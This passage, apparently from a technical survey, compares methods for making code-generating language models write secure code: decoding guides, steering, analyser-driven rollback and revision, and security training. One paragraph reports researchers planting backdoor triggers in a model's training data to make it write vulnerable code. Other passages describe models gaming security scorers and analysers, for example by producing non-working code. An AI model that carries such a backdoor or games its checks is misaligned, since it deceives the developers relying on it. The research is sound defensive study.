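so a prompt that looks riskier gets a stronger bias.

For example, a model asked to list a directory's contents might begin with `os`, which often leads to an unsafe shell command, or with `subprocess`, which can run a command without a shell. Their scores in the table are −0.45 and 0.75. If the prompt scores 0.4, the biases are −0.27 and +0.45, and the odds of `subprocess` against `os` roughly double. If the probability of `subprocess` was 40% and that of `os` 60%, they become 58% and 42%. At the default temperature of 0.1, if the software applies temperature after the bias, the probability of `subprocess` is 2% without the bias and 96% with it.

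A single score per token is crude, because a token can appear in both safe and unsafe code. In Huang and colleagues' example of a command injection, the safe and vulnerable programs both use `subprocess`, but the vulnerable one uses it with `shell=True`. The words `if` and `return` have the highest possible score everywhere, and `fake` has −0.33, which probably reflects the training programs more than any danger.

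Even so, the bias had a large effect on the security tasks. Huang and colleagues ran the trained Seed-Coder-8B with and without it:

| Seed-Coder-8B | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9% | 61.8% |
| Trained, bias off | 84.8% | 61.5% |
| Trained, bias on | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| Trained, random scores in the table | 70.2% | 61.1% |

The new weights alone brought no improvement, so the gain came from adding the bias. The results with random scores show that the learned values matter. Across all five models, DeepGuard's secure-pass@1 was 1.6 to 19 points higher than that of the corresponding original model.

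The cost shows up on ordinary programming tasks. On HumanEval, turning the bias on lowered pass@1 for all three models tested, and two of them fell below the original model:

| HumanEval pass@1 | Original model | Trained, bias off | Trained, bias on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.4% | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 34.8% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 72.1% |

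The bias raised Seed-Coder-8B's score by 19 points on the security tasks and lowered it by 7.5 on HumanEval. If a point matters equally on both, leaving the bias on helps overall only when more than about 28% of a user's tasks resemble the security tasks. A user can also turn it on just for selected tasks, such as writing code that handles outside input.

Because DeepGuard computes the bias from the prompt, it can't respond to a risk that appears halfway through the program. Huang and colleagues tried recomputing the bias during generation. For a 300-token program, recomputing it every 64 tokens added 39% to the running time, and recomputing it at every token made generation about 35 times slower. They measured only the speed of this variant, so its effect on security is unknown.

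### Steering inside the model

DeepGuard's analyser reads the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes on the way to the logits. Huang and colleagues found that in four of five models, the difference between vulnerable and secure code was clearest in a middle layer and had faded by the last one. A model's hidden states can therefore contain information about a weakness without that information having much effect on which token it chooses. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* similarly reports that internal representations distinguish vulnerable from secure code more accurately than the model does when asked.

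Other methods change the hidden states directly. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses the update

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\sigma}$$

where **x** is a hidden state, **v** is a direction that leads from vulnerable towards secure code, and σ is the usual spread of each component. The strength α is then roughly the number of standard deviations by which the state moves. The layer matters a great deal. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), steering had a strong effect at layers 13 to 15 and almost none at early or late layers. It was also easier to push the model towards vulnerable code than towards secure code.

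SCoDE trains a steering matrix for the model's final layer, the output embedding layer, which converts the last hidden state into logits. It applies the matrix through contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions and favours tokens that are more likely in one than in the other.

### The guides in an outside test

CoSec, SCoDE and DeepGuard come from overlapping groups of researchers. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, tested all three on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, generating 100 programs per task. They were promoting a rival method, but they used the settings that each method's developers recommend. The table gives secure-pass@1:

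| Model | No guide | CoSec | SCoDE | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 59.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 60.9% | 57.2% | 67.8% |

CoSec made little difference on average, and SCoDE lowered the score of three of the six models. Both methods reduced pass@1 on all six. DeepGuard did best overall but did not help StarCoder2-3B. Nearly all of that model's working programs were secure with DeepGuard, but its pass@1 fell from 89.4% to 60.0%, which cancelled the gain in security.

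CoSec roughly doubled the time to generate 20 tokens, while SCoDE added 4% to 33% and DeepGuard 5% to 15%. Like CoSec, CoGATE runs a second model, so its slowdown should be similar. Hu and colleagues describe the gate's own overhead as negligible but did not measure it.

### What a guide has learned

CoSec's small model, SCoDE's matrix and DeepGuard's token scores all come from training on examples of vulnerable and secure code, and DeepGuard retrains the main model too. This training needs little compute. In Wang and colleagues' test, it took less than half an hour on one graphics processor for CoSec and up to about five hours for SCoDE. But because these methods depend on security training, their gains aren't evidence that decoding can replace it. Fu and colleagues' constraints need no security training, but a person has to supply the security knowledge.

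A guide may also fail on weaknesses missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues say CoSec's drawbacks include needing a second model, slower generation, and dependence on how well the second model generalises. Wang and colleagues tested generalisation with 12 tasks on four CWE types that neither CoSec nor DeepGuard had been trained on. CoSec did better than unguided generation on four of the six models, while DeepGuard did worse on five.

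With DeepGuard, every working program in Wang and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was secure, but the share of programs that worked fell from 63% to 39%. The share that were both correct and secure fell from 57.5% to 39%. Huang and colleagues had reported that DeepGuard generalises well to the same four types, but they measured only how often working programs were secure, and by that measure this result would be perfect.

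## Rolling back and regenerating when an analyser raises an alert

A static analyser can guide a model without access to token probabilities, because it needs only the text written so far. When a model completes the injectable line in `find_user`, an analyser with a rule against building queries by joining strings can flag it. The software that runs the model can then stop generation, delete the line, add a warning about SQL injection to the prompt and have the model continue from the line above. The warning should make the model more likely to use the question mark placeholder.

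*ROCODE* (2024) similarly rolls back after compile and runtime errors, but it also penalises the tokens that led to the error, which requires control of the decoding loop. The version with a warning works through any API that can continue a partial answer, but the APIs for the newest closed models from Anthropic and Google can't do this.

### Two ways of passing on an alert

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, a study led by researchers at the University of Luxembourg, tests two versions of the procedure. Both run Semgrep with 225 security rules each time the model completes a line, if the code so far parses.

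In the first version, Comment, the model writes a comment before each block of code, such as "We will now open the database". After an alert, the software cuts the program back to the last such comment before the flagged line. It then inserts a second comment, "I will avoid this issue", followed by the analyser's message.

The second version, Steering, changes the prompt and leaves no trace in the code:

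1. Delete the flagged line and everything after it.
2. Add the rule's name, its CWE number, the analyser's message and a recommended fix to the end of the user's message. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
3. Continue from the cut. If the same alert comes back, delete the whole program and start again, because an earlier decision, such as importing a certain library, may be causing it.
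4. After five rollbacks, let the model finish with the analyser switched off.

GPT-5.2 wrote one recommended fix for each rule in advance, so the fixes can't explain how a weakness might arise in a particular task. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that security hints work better when they include that explanation.

### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers compared Comment and Steering with methods that revise finished programs. In FDSP, the model turns a report from the analyser Bandit into several candidate fixes and applies them until Bandit raises no alert. PromSec rewrites the prompt and uses Bandit to score the results. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser, so its results show the effect of revision alone.

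The three benchmarks were chosen to differ in how useful alerts should be. RiskyPy has 73 Python tasks, selected because analysers flagged a model's solutions to them. Analysers rarely raise an alert on the 140 tasks of SecEvalPlus, and the most common alert on 84 Python tasks from BaxBench conflicts with what the task requires. An LLM judge decided which RiskyPy programs were secure, while the other two benchmarks used security tests and live exploits, so the analysers that guided generation were not used to evaluate the results.

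The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a program that was both functional and secure:

| Method | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | Output tokens on RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 31.4% | 38.9% | 1× |
| Comment | 45.7% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 31.2% | 2.4% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% | 18.3× |
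| PromSec | 44.7% | 29.3% | 38.1% | 24.1× |

On RiskyPy, Steering came within two points of FDSP using less than a fifth of the tokens. It made more programs secure, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine did almost as well without any analyser, so much of the gain may come from giving the model another chance to make the code secure. Comment, which passes on the analyser's message without a recommended fix, didn't help on RiskyPy. The recommendations may therefore matter more than the rollback, although Steering and Comment also differ in where they cut the program.

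Steering saves tokens but does not always save time. DeepSeek's model took about 2 seconds per RiskyPy program without guidance. Steering took 9.6 times as long, compared with 8 times for FDSP, because running the analyser after every line and restarting the request after every alert added more time than the token savings removed. With the slower Qwen2.5-72B, Steering took only 1.7 times as long as unguided generation.

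The RiskyPy percentages also depend on how strict the judge is. Two software engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66% of them. The judge agreed with one on 74% and with the other on 72%.

Neither of the other models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, improved significantly with any method on any benchmark.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so guidance had few alerts to act on. None of the SecEvalPlus gains in the table is statistically significant.

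On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged at least 80% of the insecure working programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. Of DeepSeek's working programs, 45.5% were insecure, compared with 47.6% of those with an alert, so an alert was almost no help in telling whether a program was insecure. After about half the alerts, the model was asked to change code that was already secure.

### Alerts that contradict the task

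*BaxBench* tests each web application from outside its container, so the specification given to the model requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect. Semgrep has a rule against this because it can expose a server by accident.

The rule interrupted Steering in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. In 79 of them, the model removed the required address, even though the prompt included an instruction to put the task first. The researchers call this overcompliance. The model usually replaced the address with one that accepts connections only from the same machine, so nothing outside the container could reach the server.

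With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that an exploit broke also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this doesn't necessarily mean the code was more secure, because an exploit can't reach a disconnected server either. FDSP made the same change so consistently that only 2.4% of the applications still worked. A developer who tests a server only on their own machine wouldn't notice the fault until deployment.

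Models don't follow every alert. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program receives as input, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek's model kept the flagged request in 53% of those cases, far too few for a developer to rely on it to reject bad alerts.

### Fixes that need restructuring

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of cases that Steering solved minus the percentage that it broke. A case counts as solved if the unguided program was insecure and the guided one worked and was secure.

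| What the rule flags | Usual fix | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | swap one library for another | −6 | +3 | +28 |
| `eval` | rewrite the code that evaluates input | −32 | −33 | +64 |
| `pickle` | change how the program stores data | −50 | −21 | +42 |
| `shell=True` | split the command into arguments | −28 | −4 | −2 |
| Server open to other machines | none, if the task requires it | −26 | −16 | −23 |

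Some of these figures rest on few cases, only 6 to 14 per model for `pickle`, but the models differed greatly on `eval`. Both Qwen models often deleted the call and then failed to build a working program without it, while DeepSeek's model solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-72B did no better on this rule than the 14-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's model is also newer and from another developer, and the study can't separate these causes. Semgrep's severity ratings didn't show which alerts were worth passing on, since the XML and `shell=True` rules both have its top rating.

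### Fewer alerts without more security

Four of the methods (Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP) passed alerts to three models, giving 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alert rose significantly in all 12. The independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two, Steering and FDSP with DeepSeek's model.

For Steering with that model, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 47 percentage points, but the share of working, secure programs rose by only 12. With Comment, the first share rose from 10.0% to 22.4%, while the second fell by 7 points. An experimenter who scored Comment with the same analyser that guided it would have reported a clear improvement, even though the method probably did harm.

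An analyser's individual alerts can be wrong even when its overall score is plausible. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) checked 1,080 generated programs by hand and found 61% secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but its verdict was correct for only 65% of the programs.

Code can also satisfy an analyser by ceasing to work. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, had GPT-4o revise programs for up to ten rounds, which cut the share with security issues from over 40% to 13% by Bandit's count. One program counted the rows of a table whose name the caller supplied. Bandit objected to inserting the name into the query, so GPT-4o wrote this instead:

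```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

SQLite doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so a query that uses one fails every time. The safe fix is to check the name against a list of permitted tables. Blyth and colleagues' procedure rejects a revision that fails tests the earlier version passed, but if both versions fail, it keeps the one with the less serious alerts.

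*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared an analyser loop with best-of-n sampling, giving each the same number of model calls. The best-of-n ranker also used analyser alerts. The loop did better only on the number of issues its own analysers counted, which included poor style as well as security flaws. An LLM judge rated the loop's code lower on all four models. The loop also lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+ by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt, even though it checked revisions against public tests. That loss may be specific to HumanEval+, because no method changed correctness significantly on programming contests held after the models' training.

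### Retrying the whole program

A developer without access to partial answers can scan the finished program and ask for a new one if the scan raises an alert. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on several GPT models in *SecureForge*. They gave the model the flagged line numbers and regenerated the program up to 36 times, stopping once Semgrep raised no alert.

Their main method improves the system prompt that the model starts with. It searches for harmless-looking coding requests that lead a model to write flawed code, creates many variations of them, and uses the failures to optimise the prompt. This costs about $150 per model on average. The resulting prompts reduced vulnerabilities by up to 48% and left the share of programs that passed their tests about the same.

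A few retries with the optimised prompt cleared the alerts in more scenarios than 30 retries with ordinary prompts, including one that asked for secure code. On some tasks, the model evidently repeats the same flaw when retried with an ordinary prompt, as it does when a user samples many programs at once.

The retry experiment used Semgrep both to decide when to stop retrying and to score the results, and it counted programs whether or not they passed their tests. It therefore shows how quickly each prompt leads to code that Semgrep doesn't flag, but gives little indication of how many usable, secure programs a developer would get.

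### Revising with retrieved advice

SOSecure, introduced in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026), adds an explanation of the danger. It draws on answers and comments about security from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After a model has written a program, SOSecure finds the five answers whose code best matches the program's on distinctive words such as `shell=True`. It gives these answers and their comments to GPT-4, which revises the program once or leaves it unchanged.

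On 240 flagged Python programs from real conversations with chatbots, the share of flagged flaws that the analysers no longer detected was:

| What GPT-4 received | No longer detected |
|---|---|
| No security guidance | 37.5% |
| A request to revise the code for security | 41.2% |
| The CWE label of the flaw | 45.8% |
| Stack Overflow discussions | 96.7% |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that explaining a weakness helps much more than naming it. For C, the result was 73.3% with the discussions and 53.3% without guidance, but those percentages appear to represent only 11 and 8 of 15 programs.

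Mukherjee and Hellendoorn used CodeQL and Bandit both to select the flawed programs and to score the revisions, so the 96.7% can't be compared with the results of the Luxembourg study. They found no new flaws with these tools, but they ran no systematic functional tests and checked only ten revised programs per dataset by hand. Some of the retrieved advice was out of date, such as discussions recommending now-deprecated versions of an encryption protocol.

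In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) instead retrieve earlier successful repairs and combine them with reports from a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths. The share of CodeLlama-7B's programs with critical security defects fell from 58.6% to 22.2%, but the measurement again involved tools from the loop.

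### Does repeated revision add flaws?

Revising a program can fix one flaw and introduce another. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) measured both effects in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*. Five open-weight models wrote programs for 1,404 prompts and revised every program three times, using reports from a rule-based detector. The average share of programs without an alert rose from 70.7% to 76.7% after the first round, 78.4% after the second and 79.4% after the third. By the third round, revision was also introducing alerts in 1% to 2% of programs that had been clean before. A loop that revises only flagged programs would avoid this. The study didn't test whether the programs still worked.

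Repeatedly asking a model to improve code can do much more damage without an analyser's report. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure C and Java programs ten times each, under four kinds of instruction. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities and requests for speed led to 124. In one case, the model removed a bounds check at the first request for speed. Requests to improve security still led to 38 vulnerabilities, partly because the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own. No person corrected the code between rounds, so this is close to a worst case, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

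Rejecting any revision that raises a new alert doesn't fully prevent this decline. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano revise programs with complete defences for ten rounds. Without a check, 11.5% of the programs ended up with more serious Semgrep alerts than they started with. Rejecting every revision that raised a new alert cut this to zero, but the share of programs in which an LLM reviewer found more hidden security problems than at the start rose from 12.5% to 20.8%.

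That rise is from 12 to 20 of the 96 sequences of revisions, which could be chance. But the examples show how an analyser can miss such losses. In one, a model asked to simplify some database code deleted the function that validated the user's input. The query still used placeholders, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised an alert. The researchers' own system records such functions and rejects revisions that remove them. Together with tests, limits on the size of each change and feedback on rejected attempts, this reduced the hidden losses to 2.1%, but only 77% of the requested changes went through.

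### When to use the loop and when to stop

Before switching on an analyser loop, a developer should have a model write a few dozen programs for typical tasks, run the analyser on them, and ask someone to review both the flagged and the unflagged ones. If the analyser misses most of the insecure programs, the loop can't do much to improve security. If it flags secure programs as often as insecure ones, the loop will mostly regenerate sound code.

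Running the loop on the same tasks with and without each rule, and counting the programs it fixes and breaks, can then show which rules to keep and whether the model can handle the fixes. The best candidates are rules that call for a simple substitution, such as a safer XML parser. Rules that forbid something the specification or deployment requires should be filtered out before the model receives the alert, because telling the model to ignore them failed in 79 of 83 cases.

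A revision should replace the previous version only if it passes the same functional tests and keeps the existing validation and permission checks. Datta and colleagues recommend one round of revision by default, with further rounds only for programs that remain flagged. They recommend stopping when the net gain is small or new flaws are nearly as common as repairs. The gains from repeated attempts to fix functional errors also shrink quickly. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), a version of GPT-4 was gaining almost nothing by the third attempt, while a 7-billion-parameter model still benefited from the fifth.

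If the same alert keeps returning, regenerating the code from scratch may work better than repairing it again. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes clearing the conversation and giving the model only the original problem. For a security flaw, SecureForge's results suggest also changing the prompt. If the alert still appears, the developer should send the program and the alert to a human reviewer, because the code may be unsafe or the rule may be wrong for the task.

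## Comparing decoding controls with training on security

An analyser loop that corrects the injectable query in `find_user` has to correct it again on the next request, because the model still gives the quotation mark the highest probability. Training can change that probability, and it can use some of the same labelled examples and security scores that guide decoding.

### Adding a small trained part

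The lightest training methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of added parameters. Prompt tuning trains vectors that are placed before the input like extra words, but match no real text. Prefix tuning, which SVEN uses, adds such vectors at every layer. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix.

Lee and colleagues compared seven methods of this kind on the eight older models from their temperature experiment. They trained on 140,668 Python programs that they had screened and repaired with three scanners. Prompt tuning did best on seven of the models, where the share of programs that compile and trigger no alert rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. CodeGen2 16B scored highest, rising from 67.28% to 80.86%, while its pass@1 on HumanEval hardly changed (19.9% to 20.7%). Two of the seven methods lowered the security score on most of the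 models.

About half of CodeGen2 16B's gain came from code that compiled more often (95.5% of programs, up from 86.8%) and half from fewer alerts. For CodeLlama 7B, which went from 55.1% to 71.8%, most of the gain came from fewer alerts. The scanners used to screen the training programs were also used in the grading, so some of the improvement may come from code that avoids triggering those scanners' rules. The results by temperature imply a gain of 9 points for CodeGen2 16B instead of 13.6.

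The improvement depended heavily on the type of weakness. Injection flaws fell by about 92%, but path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) and hard-coded credentials barely improved. A model can learn to use placeholders as a pattern because they are the right choice in almost any database query, whereas the folders a user may read depend on the application. The gain was also smaller in Java, where prompt tuning raised CodeLlama's score by only 4.8 points.

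Training on clean code can also partly undo sabotage. Lee and colleagues planted triggers in CodeGen 6B's training data that made the model write vulnerable code in 19 of 36 tests. Prompt or prefix tuning cut this to 7, although SQL injections rose from 3 to 4.

### Task vectors against decoding guides

Wang and colleagues, whose test of CoSec, SCoDE and DeepGuard appeared earlier, were mainly testing a way to change the weights by arithmetic. They trained each model once to prefer the secure program in 803 pairs and once to prefer the vulnerable one. Subtracting the original weights from each result gives two task vectors, τ_sec and τ_insec, which they combined as

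$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

with θ = 1.5. A user can change θ without any further training.

The method depends on how the two vectors are trained. With ordinary training, they point in similar directions because both models mostly learn the general style of the examples. Subtracting one vector then removes useful coding ability. Wang and colleagues instead focused training on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable programs differ. With this training, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions for four of the six models.

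They compared the result with the decoding guides, SVEN and SafeCoder. SafeCoder is a form of instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with answers. It raises the probability of secure code, lowers that of vulnerable code, and mixes in general programming exercises to preserve correctness. The table averages the scores over the six models:

| Method | What it changes | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | secure-pass@1 on four other CWE types |
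|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 86% | 62% | 52% |
| CoSec | decoding | 81% | 62% | 54% |
| SCoDE | decoding | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| DeepGuard | weights and decoding | 78% | 70% | 43% |
| SVEN | trained prefix | 81% | 66% | 60% |
| SafeCoder | weights | 82% | 72% | 74% |
| Task vectors | weights | 89% | 79% | 71% |

Task vectors had the highest secure-pass@1 on five of the six models. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where SafeCoder reached 79.3% and task vectors reached 68.2%, only two points above the original model.

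The 79% average is probably somewhat high, because Wang and colleagues chose the formula and the value of θ using the same 17 tasks. Their security training averaged 68% without the subtraction, which is below DeepGuard. The last column is better evidence for task vectors, since those 12 tasks were not used to choose the formula or θ, and their CWE types were absent from the 803 pairs. SafeCoder's training data included three of the four types, so its 74% is weaker evidence of how well it generalises.

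Decoding controls can outperform training, however. On CodeGen, Fu and colleagues' hand-written constraints produced a far larger gain than SVEN's trained prefix, although a person had to identify the weakness in advance.

### Editing a few parameters

Model editing makes a targeted change to a small part of the network. UltraEdit, one of the methods Sun and colleagues tested, calculates the change from examples of secure code, without repeated rounds of training. It takes 50 to 100 seconds for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

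The edits improved security more than CoSec did on the CWE types in the examples, but they often damaged other abilities. UltraEdit cut CodeGen-6B's pass@1 on HumanEval from 18.6% to 10.4% at a temperature of 0.1. Another method, DINM, had the largest security gains but cut Llama 3.1 8B's pass@1 from 38.1% to 24.0%. The security gains also carried over unevenly to 17 other CWE types, on which UltraEdit barely improved Llama 3.1 8B.

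Sun and colleagues' remedy, SafeEdit, first applies UltraEdit, then trains the model on general programming while penalising changes to the edited parameters. On the 91 prompts of CodeGuard+, its secure-pass@1 averaged 50.3% across eight models, compared with 44.3% for the original models and 36.6% for CoSec. About a third of the six-point gain over the original models came from producing more working programs.

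Training and decoding controls can also reinforce each other. At a temperature of 0.8, adding CoSec to SafeEdit raised the security-only rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 72.1% to 79.4% and its HumanEval score from 28.2% to 29.0%. At 0.1, adding CoSec lowered the security rate slightly, which fits its tendency to reject secure proposals at low temperatures. Models can also be trained to work with a decoding control, as when Biagiola and colleagues trained models to write code that their constrainer accepts.

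### Reinforcement learning with a security score

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write secure code without a secure example for each task. The model writes several programs for a prompt, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used an 8-billion-parameter model as the scorer and 24,000 prompts designed to elicit particular weaknesses. Because a model could earn a perfect security score by writing nothing, they also rewarded programs that stayed close in length and structure to the original model's output for the same prompt.

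The joint score is zero for an insecure program and the share of the task completed for a secure one. It rose by 2 to 3.5 points on three models, for example from 32.5% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. SafeCoder lowered the same model's score to 20.2%.

Wang and colleagues had found the opposite for SafeCoder, which raised secure-pass@1 from 60.0% to 75.3% on a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model. The benchmarks differ, but the starting models may matter more. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SafeCoder raised HumanEval+ pass@1 from 26% to 35% on the older CodeLlama-7B but lowered it from 80% to 62% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Both models' developers had already instruction-tuned them. SafeCoder's general exercises may have improved on the older model's training and overwritten some of the newer model's better training. A team that applies an established training method to a new model therefore needs to measure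 correctness again.

Other work varies the reward. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens so that training focuses on the lines that matter for security, and reports fewer vulnerabilities on several benchmarks. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combines a functional score with Bandit's alerts, but Bandit flagged nothing in the small evaluation, so the experiment gives no evidence of a security gain.

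### How selection resembles training

Wu and colleagues conclude that models already contain secure coding knowledge, which a suitable reward can bring out. Best-of-n selection relies on the same assumption and is closely related mathematically to training with a reward.

Suppose that a scorer never gives two programs the same score, and a user keeps the best of *n* samples. Take a program that scores higher than a share *u* of everything the model writes. It wins only if the other *n* − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model. It is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the selected programs:

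$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents the formula as an upper bound, because ties between scores make the true divergence smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. With a pass-or-fail check that 30% of programs pass, for instance, the divergence cannexceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, however many samples the user draws.

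Reinforcement learning often maximises the average score minus a penalty, λ times the same divergence. The ideal solution, which Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, uses as a starting point, multiplies the original probability of each program by *e* raised to its score divided by λ, and then rescales. If a program scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, this multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\lambda}$. The table sets λ so that both methods give the same result on a task where the original model passes 30% of the time:

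| Original chance of passing | Best of 16 | Ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 15% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither decoding controls nor training can produce a program to which the original model gives zero probability. Ideal training does far better than decoding controls on rare programs, but real training can only reward programs that the model samples. If the model samples eight programs per prompt, a program with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of these groups of eight.

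Training has two advantages over selection that the table doesn't show. A model may apply what it learns on one task to others, whereas selection carries nothing over from one task to the next. Training on written examples, as in SafeCoder, can also teach a model to write code that it would never have sampled otherwise.

Errors in the score limit both selection and training. Wu and colleagues' scorer caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. If half the test programs were vulnerable, it must have flagged about 56% of the secure ones. Suppose a model writes secure code 30% of the time and the scorer makes its errors at random. Even if every delivered program passed this scorer, only about half would be secure, whichever approach was used. Training can also add errors, because over many updates a model can learn to write the kinds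 of program that the scorer wrongly accepts. Selecting from 16 samples leaves the model unchanged, so the scorer can only let through mistakes the model already makes.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If training only made good programs more frequent, a user with enough samples and a reliable check could get the same result from the original model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supported that premise with results from mathematics. Trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts.

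*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues against the measure because a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, especially over many attempts. When an answer counts as a success only if the reasoning is also sound, the evidence favours the view that training improves reasoning.

Yang found that many of the reported crossovers were too small to distinguish from chance. On 1,060 new mathematics problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their originals somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two trained models with 7 billion parameters did not. The two smaller models also did not fall behind on 542 Python problems when they could write up to 8,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both were behind at every number of attempts up to 64 because they hit the limit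 more often than their originals.

The real losses came from a few problems. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On 2% to 3% of problems, training made the model settle on one wrong answer. Yang studied correctness, but if training made a model settle on one insecure answer in the same way, every sample would have the same flaw and a selector would have no secure sample to choose.

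For repairs to real software, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports gains at both one and eight attempts:

| Training | 270 held-out issues, pass@1 | pass@8 | SWE-bench Pro, pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 46.7% | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Supervised examples | 35.2% | 51.1% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% | 20.2% | 22.8% |

On the held-out issues, eight attempts by the original model with a perfect selector would solve slightly more issues than one attempt by the fully trained model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, one attempt by the trained model solved nearly three times as many issues as eight by the original. Most of that improvement came from the supervised examples. For a user who can run only a few attempts at hard tasks, training therefore helps more than sampling, though thousands of attempts might eventually close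 the gap.

### Paying once or on every request

Wang and colleagues' measurements for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show how the costs compare:

| Method | Training, in hours on one graphics processor | Time to generate 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.51 s |
| CoSec | 0.37 | 1.14 s |
| SCoDE | 4.47 | 0.68 s |
| DeepGuard | 1.37 | 0.54 s |
| SVEN | 0.69 | 0.61 s |
| SafeCoder | 15.17 | 0.51 s |
| Task vectors | 1.29 | 0.51 s |

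CoSec needs the least training but adds about 9 seconds to a 300-token program. If the processor handles one request at a time, SafeCoder uses less total processor time than CoSec after about 5,700 such programs, despite its longer training. DeepGuard adds under half a second per program, so SafeCoder needs about 118,000 programs to make up the difference. SVEN keeps the original weights but slows generation because the model attends to SVEN's prefix at every step.

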